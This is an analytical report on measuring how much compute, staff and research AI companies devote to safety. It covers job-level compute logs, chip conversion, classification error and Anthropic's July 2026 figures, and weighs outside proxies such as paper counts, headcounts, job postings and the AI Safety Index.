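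The company could truthfully announce that half of its compute goes to safety, and a critic could truthfully put the figure at 6%. Preference training accounts for 300 of the 440 hours by which the two counts differ. The 6% figure matches Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 only by coincidence.

One compromise is to divide the preference training. If a quarter of the comparisons are about honesty or dangerous requests, the company could count 75 of the 300 hours, which would bring its safety share to 27.5%. This is fairer than counting all of the hours or none, but the company chooses how to sort the comparisons, and many of them teach both safety and other behavior. If it had promised 25%, it would meet the pledge by classifying a quarter of the comparisons as safety but miss it by classifying only a tenth that way.

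Dean and Larsen would probably report 80% for capabilities, 12% for non-capabilities R&D, and 8% for misuse classifiers, which their breakdown lists separately. The 12% depends on how they apply the word "any". If the interpretability team's findings helped the company train its next model slightly faster, the team's 40 hours would count as capabilities, and the share for non-capabilities R&D would fall to 8%. If the training team also learned something from the dangerous-capability tests, that share would fall to 2%, all of it for jailbreak research.

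Under the publication rule, the company's share depends on what it is willing to publish. If it publishes only the interpretability and jailbreak research, its share is 6%, which meets the initial minimum of 5% but is 190 hours short of 25%. It could raise the share to 36% by also publishing its preference training. The rule would allow this even though the training improves the product, because competitors would benefit too.

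A more efficient safeguard can also make the company look worse. Suppose the company found a way to screen conversations just as well with 8 GPU-hours instead of 80, and used the other 72 for scaling experiments. With preference training excluded, its safety share would fall from 20% to 12.8%, although its customers would be just as safe.

### Which rule suits which use

Strict rules like those of Dean and Larsen or Westover and Sheffield are best for limiting capabilities work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should report how they use their compute and outside auditors should verify the reports, mainly to make a cap on AI R&D compute enforceable. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the remaining compute goes to safety research or to customers.

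Checking a pledge should start with what the company promised. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, so screening today's conversations and testing current models shouldn't count towards it. In the ledger, that leaves 6% at most, and less if some of the interpretability and jailbreak research is only about current models. OpenAI's 2024 wording, which referred to safety efforts across the company, could justify counting 20%, and perhaps 50%.

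If a company has promised "safety research" without giving details, it seems fair to exclude preference training, because few people would take the phrase to include training a chatbot to follow instructions. It also seems fair to exclude the routine running of classifiers, but not research on better ones. Statisticians who measure R&D have long used the Frascati criteria to separate research from routine work. Counting work by its stated purpose is good enough for a company's internal budget, where nobody gains much by mislabelling a job, but not for checking a public promise.

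A regulator setting a legal minimum has no earlier promise to interpret and may lack the staff to judge thousands of experiments. Publication suits that case best, at least if the minimum is 5%, where mistakes do little harm. At 25%, it matters much more whether researchers can work on the newest models without revealing how the company built them.

A broad count is useful for measuring what a company spends on protecting people from its current models. Classifiers, monitoring and security all belong in it, even though they are routine. But it is a mistake to compare a broad count with a demand for research. Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who argue that safety and the ethical use of AI should receive a third or more of R&D budgets for AI. The company in the ledger comfortably meets that threshold if it counts preference training, but falls short otherwise.

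For comparing companies, or one company over several years, a consistent definition of safety work matters more than exactly what the definition includes. Anthropic publishes its compute allocation as one of three measurements of the pace of AI development, and a change in its safety share can show a change in priorities only if the definition has stayed the same. It also helps to report misuse classifiers separately, because otherwise a company may appear to have become more interested in safety when it has only gained customers.

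## Measuring safety compute from company records

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could use its own records to work out how many GPU-hours it spent on safety, once it has decided which work counts. The company would log every job, convert hours on different chips to a common unit, classify the jobs, estimate how much capacity was idle, and add everything up. It could use the same log to check whether it had kept a safety pledge.

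### Logging every job

Under the proposal, each company keeps a database that accounts for all its compute. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window, and the person or account behind the job. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

- For R&D, the company records the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any further jobs and agents that the job started.
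- For customers' use of its models, it records the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and whether the conversation feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to.
- For its own use of models, such as evaluations and coding agents, it keeps similar records and notes any R&D jobs launched along the way.
- For monitoring, it also notes which jobs the monitor was watching.

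The list has no field for a job's purpose, so whoever classifies the jobs has to work it out from the code and data. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, a training script used 96,000 GPU-hours and an evaluation script used 12,400. The training script is easy to classify, but the evaluation script could be testing for deception or measuring coding skill, and someone would have to read it to find out. Pledges would be easier to check if researchers also stated each job's purpose before it ran. They might still choose a convenient label, but they wouldn't yet know whether the company would fall short of its quota.

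A log of individual jobs is a much better measure of safety compute than a count by cluster (a large group of connected chips). Suppose a company's safety cluster runs 50,000 GPU-hours of jobs in a week, but 10,000 of those are for product engineers who borrowed it. Safety researchers run another 30,000 GPU-hours on the general cluster. A count by cluster gives 50,000 GPU-hours of safety work, but the correct total is 70,000 (40,000 on the safety cluster plus 30,000 on the general one).

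AI agents make it harder to tell who a computing job was run for. If a safety researcher asks an agent to test an idea and it starts 200 experiments overnight, the log may list all 200 under the agent's account. The company can trace them back to the researcher only if it recorded which job started which. This is already a large problem. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, according to a Korean summary of the company's figures, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

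When a company runs a model for its own staff, the same chips process requests from many teams at once, so the company has to divide the hours between them. The simplest way is by each team's share of tokens. If the safety team accounts for 30% of the tokens on a server group that used 1,000 GPU-hours, the company credits it with 300 hours. But reading a token usually takes less computing than writing one, so a safety team that mostly has the model read long transcripts, while other teams have it write code, might have used only 150. A more exact rule would weight tokens read and tokens written differently.

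Training runs shared between safety and capabilities work also need a rule. Dean and Larsen's strict rule counts the whole run as capabilities work, but a company with a broader definition of safety could count the extra computing that the safety tasks require. If a run took 100,000 GPU-hours and would have taken 92,000 without the tasks that teach honesty, the company would count 8,000. This is probably fairer than dividing the GPU-hours by number of tasks, since some tasks take far more computing than others, but someone has to estimate how many GPU-hours the run would have taken without the safety tasks.

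### Converting chips to a common unit

A new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speeds in 8-bit operations per second. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

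The next table is for a company that has 1,000 GB200s for everything except safety and gives its safety team 1,000 chips of one type. All the chips run full-time.

| Safety team's 1,000 chips | Safety share of chip-hours | Safety share after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 50% | 50% |
| H100 | 50% | 28% |
| Trainium2 | 50% | 21% |

Newer chips do more computation per hour, so a company that gives its safety team old chips whenever new ones arrive could keep safety's share of chip-hours constant while safety's share of total computation fell.

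Speed on paper is also an imperfect measure, because many jobs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some need more precise arithmetic than 8-bit. If a GB200 ran the company's typical jobs only 1.5 times as fast as an H100, the safety team with H100s would have 40% of the computing, not 28%. A company could measure these speeds with its own jobs, or use rental prices, which partly reflect how useful customers find each chip. Outsiders can look up paper specifications, though. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards that companies in different jurisdictions can apply consistently, which is easier with public specifications than with each company's own speed tests. If a company publishes its conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, others can recalculate the result with different ones.

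### Classifying the jobs

A large developer runs too many jobs for people to read them all, so Dean and Larsen suggest having both AI and people classify them. Anthropic already uses its model, Claude, in a similar way to estimate how much of its R&D is automated. It compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

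Small classification errors matter a lot when safety's share is small. Suppose a company used 680,000 GPU-hours for R&D, of which 640,000 were capabilities work and 40,000 were safety research. The true safety share is 5.9%. Now suppose the classifier gets 95% of the hours right in each category:

- 5% of 640,000 capabilities hours end up under safety: 32,000
- 95% of 40,000 safety hours stay under safety: 38,000
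- reported safety hours: 70,000, or 10.3% of the total

The company would report nearly twice its real safety share without anyone trying to cheat. The errors don't cancel out, because there are 16 times as many capabilities hours as safety hours to misclassify. Counting every doubtful job as capabilities, as Westover and Sheffield prefer, would reduce this overstatement but miss more of the real safety work.

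The company can look for such errors by having people check a random sample. If it drew 400 GPU-hours at random, people correctly classified the jobs they belonged to, and the true share was 5.9%, then 19 out of 20 such samples would give an estimate between about 3.6% and 8.2%. That would be enough to show that the 10.3% was wrong, but not to decide whether the company had kept a promise of 6%. Deciding that would require a much larger sample, and in a close case the result would still depend more on the definition of safety than on the sampling.

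### Idle capacity and the total

A company can estimate idle time by subtracting logged hours from the hours its chips were available, but the remainder may also include unlogged jobs.

For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents provide 16.8 million GPU-hours in a week. If the log contains 15 million, 1.8 million are left over. If the data centres' records of power and chip activity show only 1.2 million idle hours, then 600,000 hours of work are missing from the log, or 3.6% of the company's compute. At a company that uses 4% of its compute for safety research, the missing work could be almost as large as the whole safety programme.

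This test can't catch compute that is missing from both totals. If a team rents chips from an outside company and nobody adds them to the inventory, the totals will still match. Dean and Larsen count this among the loopholes that worry them most. Invoices from cloud companies are probably the best way to find such compute.

A safety team may also reserve chips and leave some unused. If it reserves 5,000 chips for a week, it has 840,000 GPU-hours. If its jobs use 504,000, the other 336,000 are idle unless another team borrows the chips, and the hours that team uses count toward its own work. A company that credited the whole reservation to safety and also counted the borrowers' jobs would count some hours twice, and its categories would add up to more than the total. But a safety job that holds 1,000 chips while it waits for data still counts as using 1,000 chips, because GPU-hours measure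 time, not work done.

Adding up the categories can reveal a mistake. In their example, Dean and Larsen put customer service at 19% and customer traffic that feeds back into training at 2%. They define the second as a subset of the first, and a caption in their repost of the proposal describes it as "2% of it". Counted that way, the categories add up to 98%. They reach 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%, which would put all customer traffic at 21%. The difference hardly matters in a made-up example, but in a real disclosure, two percentage points could be half of the compute used for safety research.

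### How the base changes the share

A company can honestly report several different percentages from the same log. The next table uses Dean and Larsen's example and assumes that all non-capabilities R&D is safety research.

| Counted as safety | Base | Calculation | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | All compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Safety research | All compute except idle chips | 4 / 93 | 4.3% |
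| Safety research | R&D compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | R&D compute plus the classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |

A company could get an even higher figure, 11.8%, by dividing the 8 points by R&D compute alone. That would be a mistake, because the 8 points include the classifiers, which are not part of R&D compute.

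A less obvious problem with using R&D compute as the base is that safety's share also rises when the base shrinks. Dean and Larsen give a second breakdown, for a company that has moved much of its compute away from capabilities R&D. Capabilities R&D falls to 19% of all compute, non-capabilities R&D rises to 11%, and customer service rises to 51%. Safety research nearly triples as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, but its share of R&D compute rises from 5.9% to 37%.

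The company could raise safety's share of R&D compute a lot without doing any more safety research. If it cut capabilities R&D to 19% of all compute and used all the freed chips to serve customers, safety research would stay at 4% of all compute but rise to 17% of R&D compute. People who want to slow AI development might welcome that, but someone who took a promise of "15% of R&D compute for safety" to mean more safety research could reasonably feel misled. The best protection is for the company to report its safety GPU-hours along with both percentages.

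### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published figures of this kind in September 2026. It reported that safety research received 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute used for the part of that R&D done by AI. IT之家 and Park both describe the second figure as safety's share of AI-driven R&D, not as the share of compute that went to AI-driven R&D.

The two figures together put a limit on a number that neither gives directly. If the AI-driven work is part of the AI R&D in the first figure, it can't have used more than about half of the R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would be more than the 6% that safety used altogether. If it used a quarter, 3 of the 6 points were there, and safety had only 4% of the remaining R&D compute. Perhaps safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do, or perhaps the largest training runs fall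 outside AI-driven work and pull down the overall share. (Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its R&D in August doesn't help here, because that is a share of the work and not of the compute.)

IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls the shares conservative because it didn't count work that advances both capabilities and safety as safety research, and because it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. These exclusions make the figures lower than they would be under a broad definition. In Dean and Larsen's example, including the safety classifiers doubles safety's share of all compute. But the exclusions don't protect against errors in classifying the work, which are more likely to raise a small safety share than to lower it. Park says it would help outsiders if Anthropic published its category definitions with the results and if someone reran the classification on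 a random subsample of the work.

A single week is also a poor basis for judging a company. Suppose a company normally uses 60 units of compute a week for safety research and 940 for capabilities, so safety gets 6%. If it starts a training run that needs another 500 units, safety's share falls to 4%. If a run ends and 300 of the capabilities units go to customers for a while, the share rises to 8.6%. Safety research uses 60 units in all three cases. A company that publishes figures for only one week can also choose a flattering week, although there is no evidence that Anthropic did. A year of weekly figures would deal with both problems.

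The 6% is safety research's share of Anthropic's R&D compute, so we can't tell from it how much of the company's total compute went to safety. That would be 2.4% if R&D used 40% of the total, and 4.8% if R&D used 80%. We also can't tell how many GPU-hours safety research used, or whether its share was rising. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute isn't a direct measure of the company's overall safety effort. For example, a company could devote 6% of its R&D compute and 15% of its researchers to safety.

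Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes, and comparisons between developers would require common methods and independent checks. For instance, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures have different bases, and Anthropic left its classifiers out, so OpenAI's 20% for monitoring doesn't mean that it devotes more than three times as much of its compute to safety as Anthropic does.

Embedded assessors could answer many of these questions, though they may not always agree. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations.

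### What outside estimates can supply

Epoch AI estimates the total compute of companies that don't publish it. For OpenAI, it starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of power that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that this figure covers only the computing equipment and not also things like cooling. It then uses Nvidia's earlier sales to infer which chips were drawing the power, allowing a few months between sale and use. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

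Another method starts with money. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI divides the estimated rate of spending on cloud compute by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year:

> $3.58 billion / ($1.95 per hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, mainly because outsiders don't know exactly how fast Anthropic's spending was growing or what it paid per hour.

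For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the money method gives 1.64 million, close to the result from the power method. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from money and 384,000 from power. The evidence on Anthropic in 2025 is harder to reconcile. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo but allows for a larger error, since OpenAI might be biased about a competitor.

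These estimates can help check a company's log. If OpenAI's log for the end of 2025 accounted for only 900,000 H100-equivalents, a checker would have good reason to ask where the rest were. But the intervals are too wide to show whether a log is missing 5% of the company's compute, which could be more than all of its safety research uses.

Outsiders also have to decide whose compute to count. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to offer its models to their own customers. Epoch AI includes these chips in Anthropic's total, and they make up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI has a different arrangement with Microsoft, so Epoch AI leaves the equivalent chips out of OpenAI's total. If such chips are 10% of a company's total, a safety share of 4% calculated without them falls to 3.6% when they are included.

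An outside estimate of spending, combined with a share from inside the company, can give a rough idea of the amount. By You's figures, Anthropic spent about $750 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to figures Epoch AI took from press reports, R&D accounted for 60% of its compute spending in 2025. If that still held in July, 6% of the R&D compute would have cost about $27 million for the week. With R&D at 40% or 80% of the total, it would have cost $18 million or $36 million. These estimates are probably a bit high, because spending was growing during the quarter and some of it went on things other than chips.

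Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation without the company's internal figure for safety's share of its compute. Epoch AI's estimates of chips combine research, training and serving customers, and its breakdowns of spending don't list safety separately. If OpenAI's safety share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, its safety work could have had between 17,000 and 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That twentyfold range would remain even if the company's total were known exactly.

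## Estimating safety effort from publications, job postings and staff profiles

Outsiders who can't see a company's records have to estimate its safety work from proxies, usually research papers, staff numbers and job postings. These are easy to collect, but we can learn more from them about the people doing safety work than about the compute it uses. A company can also change any of them without changing how much safety work it does.

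### Counting papers

Anyone who counts safety papers has to decide where to look, which company each paper belongs to, and whether it is about safety. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand. They also used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title. They attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They kept 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, after correcting an earlier version of their code that had missed relevant papers.

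They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. The largest category, better ways of training models on human feedback, had 31 papers. Interpretability had 19, robustness (making models behave well even on unusual inputs) had 10, and safety evaluations had 9. The other 11 papers fell into five small categories, and none were about controlling a model that might have bad aims. The human feedback category includes preference training that many people would call product work, but also research on supervising AI systems whose answers people can no longer judge. A checker who rejected the whole category would be left with 49 papers.

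Those figures are more than two years old. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a newer count. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and grades nine AI companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
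| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai had no papers on the list. The list includes research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from misaligned models. It leaves out papers on capabilities and on hallucinations, as well as the model cards that companies publish with their releases. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it. OpenAI's drop from 12 papers to 9 is small enough that the change in who compiled the list might explain it.

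Anthropic published nearly twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, but its headcount grows 2.4-fold a year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. OpenAI published a quarter fewer safety papers while its staff roughly doubled. Safety papers per employee therefore fell at both companies. This is not necessarily worrying, because there is no good reason to think the companies publish the same fraction of their safety work every year.

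Another approach is to measure safety's share of everything a company publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index. The author had a language model classify each item by its title, then fitted a curve to safety's share over time. The share rose at OpenAI and perhaps slightly at DeepMind, but it clearly fell at Anthropic, even though the Future of Life Institute counted more safety papers from Anthropic every year from 2023 to 2025. One explanation the author considers is that Anthropic now posts more about capabilities and products like Claude Code. Anthropic also publishes safety research on a separate alignment site, which a count of its main blog misses.

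Safety's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of effort, because companies keep most of their capabilities research secret. Suppose a company runs 60 safety projects and 940 capabilities projects in a year. If it publishes half of the safety projects but only one in 20 of the capabilities projects, outsiders see 30 safety papers and 47 others. Safety looks like 39% of its research when it is 6%. If the company publishes one in ten capabilities projects the next year, safety's share of its papers drops to 24%, although the research hasn't changed.

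Broader definitions give much larger counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. That is about 12%, but it isn't the companies' share, because the papers come from six universities as well as five companies. The paper also found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. So a narrower count might include few papers from a company that mostly studied how to protect people from models already in use.

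All these counts miss work that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hold back research because it could help competitors or attackers, or simply because writing a paper takes effort. The counts are therefore too low, and more so in some fields than others. For example, interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish but some research on resisting attacks isn't, so a company that specialises in blocking attacks will look less active than one that specialises in interpretability.

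Companies also change what they allow their researchers to publish. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, quotes a former researcher who described a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI. By 2026 OpenAI was telling the Future of Life Institute that it had accelerated its sharing of safety work in progress, partly through an alignment blog it had launched in December. Someone counting those posts might mistake what was mostly an increase in posting for an increase in research. DeepMind, by contrast, may have become more restrictive. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports, from personal acquaintance, that some safety researchers there seem to find it harder to get permission to publish.

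Co-authorship can make a count of safety papers too high or too low. Suppose a company's researchers lead 20 safety papers in a year and help with 30 more that university groups lead. A count by first author gives 20, and a count of every paper with an author from the company gives 50. Training programmes also make papers harder to attribute. Anthropic funds outside researchers for four months and has its staff mentor them, and staff from all three leading companies mentor in a programme called MATS. If a participant lists the company as an affiliation, the company may get credit for a paper that took its own staff a few hours a week. A count by affiliation leaves out the company's help if the participant lists a university instead.

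Papers are an even worse measure of compute. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models, so 19 interpretability papers might take less compute than a single large experiment on supervising a frontier model. Under one of the less demanding interpretations of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, safety would get about 20,000 H100-equivalents running full-time, or 175 million GPU-hours a year. If OpenAI's nine safety papers from 2025 had used all of that, they would have averaged more than 19 million GPU-hours each, worth roughly $30 million to $60 million. A typical paper seems very unlikely to have used that much, but this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the compute could have gone to unpublished work.

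### Counting people

Counting staff comes closer than counting papers to what many people mean by effort. A checker can list everyone at a company who wrote or co-wrote a safety paper in the past year, but the list will include people who helped with one experiment and leave out people who never publish. Professional profiles reveal some of the people who don't publish, but many AI companies give nearly all their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", so a search by job title can miss most of a safety team. Companies usually name their teams on their websites without giving the teams' sizes.

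*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates, mainly from websites, that as of September 2025 Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These estimates are probably too low. The same list gives 10 technical safety staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there commented that he would put the number at 18. If the estimate for Anthropic were off by the same factor, the company would have had 72. The list can also miss people who split their time between safety and other research, because it covers organisations that work on safety.

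Insiders can make better estimates, at least for the people they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that August that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 of them remained. He said some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. Counting only the members of teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names would have missed them.

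The largest estimate comes from Olson's column of March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that OpenAI reportedly had around 200 of them and xAI two or three. It also notes that the count comes without a definition of a safety role. The count could include alignment researchers, people who test models by attacking them, content moderators and policy staff.

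One estimate gives OpenAI 15 safety researchers in September 2025, and another gives it about 200 safety staff six months later. OpenAI's headcount doubles in a year, so a team of 15 that grew at the same rate would have had about 21 people by then. OpenAI may have hired a lot of safety staff in between, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in who each estimate counted.

Relabelling staff, or reclassification, can shift a count just as much. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has a safety team of 80:

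- 12 researchers work full-time on alignment and interpretability.
- 8 testers spend half their time on dangerous-capability tests and the other half measuring coding skill for the training team.
- 20 engineers run the misuse classifiers.
- 40 trust-and-safety staff review accounts that users have reported.

Under a narrow definition, the company counts only time spent on technical research into severe risks, which comes to 12 researchers plus half of 8 testers, or 16 full-time equivalents. Under a broad definition, it counts everyone on the team. The company then reorganises three times, but everyone keeps doing the same work.

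| What the company does | Narrow count | Broad count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with a safety team of 80 | 16 | 80 |
| Merges a 30-person fraud team into it | 16 | 110 |
| Renames ten engineers who train the chatbot to follow instructions "alignment engineers" and adds them to the team | 16 | 120 |
| Moves the 12 researchers into product groups | 16 | 108 |

If the company had promised to put a tenth of its staff on safety, it would have gone from missing the target, at 8%, to meeting it, at 10.8%, while the narrow share stayed at 1.6%. But outsiders can only calculate the narrow share if they know what staff work on. An outsider who applied the narrow definition to the team's current members would find 4 full-time equivalents after the last step, and might conclude that the company had dropped most of its safety research.

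As with compute, which count applies depends on the wording of the promise, but even a promise to protect users of today's products would hardly cover the fraud team.

### Reading job postings

Companies publish their job postings, so a checker can count them without guessing from job titles on social media. A posting is evidence of where a company intends to grow, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken the job. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing can lead to ten hires, one, or none.

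Denain and Hutcheson analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These figures are a good sign of where the companies were expanding, but the analysis doesn't give a separate share for safety work, which could be spread across research, engineering and policy roles.

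No public dataset seems to track safety's share of developers' job openings over time under a fixed definition. In the smaller counts that exist, the share depends heavily on which roles are counted as safety. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* is an unsigned analysis of 3,156 postings at 25 companies, last updated in May 2026. For Anthropic, it lists 18 roles in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety, and 25 in legal and compliance. Together these are 21% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 430. Safety's share is therefore 4% with only the first category, 15% with the first two, and 21% with all three. The site gives little detail about how it sorted the roles, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

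*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter, uses different categories for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It groups AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineers together, but counts alignment and interpretability as research. A company that hired ten security engineers would therefore look more interested in safety than one that hired ten alignment researchers. The newsletter reports that Anthropic had the most safety openings and that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring.

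A team may have no public openings for several reasons. OpenAI had only seven research postings across ten named research teams, and according to the newsletter, the teams might be full, hiring privately, or finished with their research phase. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2026 still named an alignment group, so a team can exist without public openings. Companies can also fill safety roles internally, as OpenAI partly did when it set up Superalignment.

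Replacement hiring biases the proxy in the other direction. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, and advertises 400 jobs, 40 of them in safety. Safety has 5% of the staff but 10% of the openings. If the company fills every job and nobody leaves, safety's share of the staff rises to 5.8%. But suppose 30 of the 40 safety openings replace people who have left, while all the other jobs are new. Safety then has 110 of 2,370 employees, so its share falls to 4.6%, although an outsider who saw only the careers page would have expected it to rise.

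Postings are also easy to fake. A company could keep a few attractive safety roles open all year and never fill them. Checking whether new names later appear on the relevant team helps, but that evidence comes from counting staff rather than from the postings.

### How the AI Safety Index combines the evidence

The Future of Life Institute collects more of this evidence in one place than anyone else. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff gathered public information up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, in xAI's case for the first time since the first edition.

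Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The institute let the experts decide how much each indicator should count. It averaged their grades for each area, then averaged those scores to get an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

Two of the 37 indicators, the paper count above and support for outside researchers, come close to measuring safety effort. The support includes mentoring, model access and money, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million for a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Both indicators belong to an area called existential safety, which also covers the companies' strategies for controlling very powerful AI and their monitoring of models used internally. Anthropic has the most papers on the list but got only a D+ in this area. The experts were judging whether the companies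 are prepared for extreme risks, and a company can work hard on a problem and still be far from ready.

The survey could have given much better staff numbers, but only Z.ai provided one. The institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff were on its safety research teams, counting each person once, by primary team, and asked it to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai reported more than ten people, working on product safety such as blocking jailbreaks. A paper count would have missed them all, because Z.ai has no papers on the institute's list. OpenAI named eight teams and projects and Anthropic named several teams, but neither said how many people were on them.

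Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so companies have some reason to respond. They have less reason to answer awkward questions, since a company can skip the staff numbers and still count as having taken part. The institute also says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. When a company discloses little, the institute often can't tell how much it does. A grade in the index is therefore useful for comparing companies' disclosure and governance, but it doesn't measure how much they devote to safety.

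### Combining proxies into a range

When a checker has several weak proxies, it is better to work out the lowest and highest numbers compatible with all the evidence than to average the proxies. Most of the proxies' errors are biases, and the average of two counts that are too low is also too low.

Suppose a company of 1,500 people has promised to put 20% of its staff, or 300 people, on technical safety research. A checker finds 60 employees listed as authors on safety papers and 80 whose profiles describe safety research. Forty people are in both groups, so the checker has 100 names.

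The overlap gives a rough idea of how many people both lists missed. Half of the people with safety profiles also appear as authors (40 out of 80). If authorship catches half of the safety staff in general, then the 60 authors are half of the total:

> 60 × 80 / 40 = 120 people

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. It only works if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Here it probably does, because researchers who publish also tend to describe their work in public, while those on secret projects do neither. The true number is therefore probably above 120. To be generous, the checker might double 120 to 240. If the company also has 15 safety openings and each leads to three hires, that adds 45, for an upper limit of 285.

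Since 285 is still below 300, the company has probably broken its promise. If it had promised 10% of its staff, or 150 people, the evidence wouldn't show whether it had kept its promise. If it had promised 5%, or 75 people, the 100 names wouldn't prove that it had, because authorship and profiles don't reveal how people spend their time. If those 100 people spent an average of 60% of their time on safety, they would amount to 60 full-time researchers, and the company could still be 15 short.

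The two lists also have to come from different evidence. If a checker found most of the profiles by looking up names listed on papers, the overlap would be large regardless of the team's size. Published headcounts can have the same problem when they are based on websites where companies present their research.

The same reasoning gives a rough test when applied to Olson's count. If the four companies she covered had together promised to put 20% of their staff on safety, they would have needed about 2,200 people. For them to have kept that promise, her count of 373 would have to have missed five of every six, which is hard to believe unless the promise covered many kinds of work that she excluded. A promise of 5% would have required 550 people, so she would have to have missed only a third of them, which could easily happen when the category is undefined.

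Proxies can therefore refute a pledge, but only under fairly strict conditions:

- The company promised the thing that the proxy measures. Staff lists can refute a promise of people, not a promise of GPU-hours.
- The checker used the broadest definition that the wording of the pledge allows. If the company in the example had promised "safety staff" and had 120 people in trust and safety, the upper limit would be 405, and the refutation would fail.
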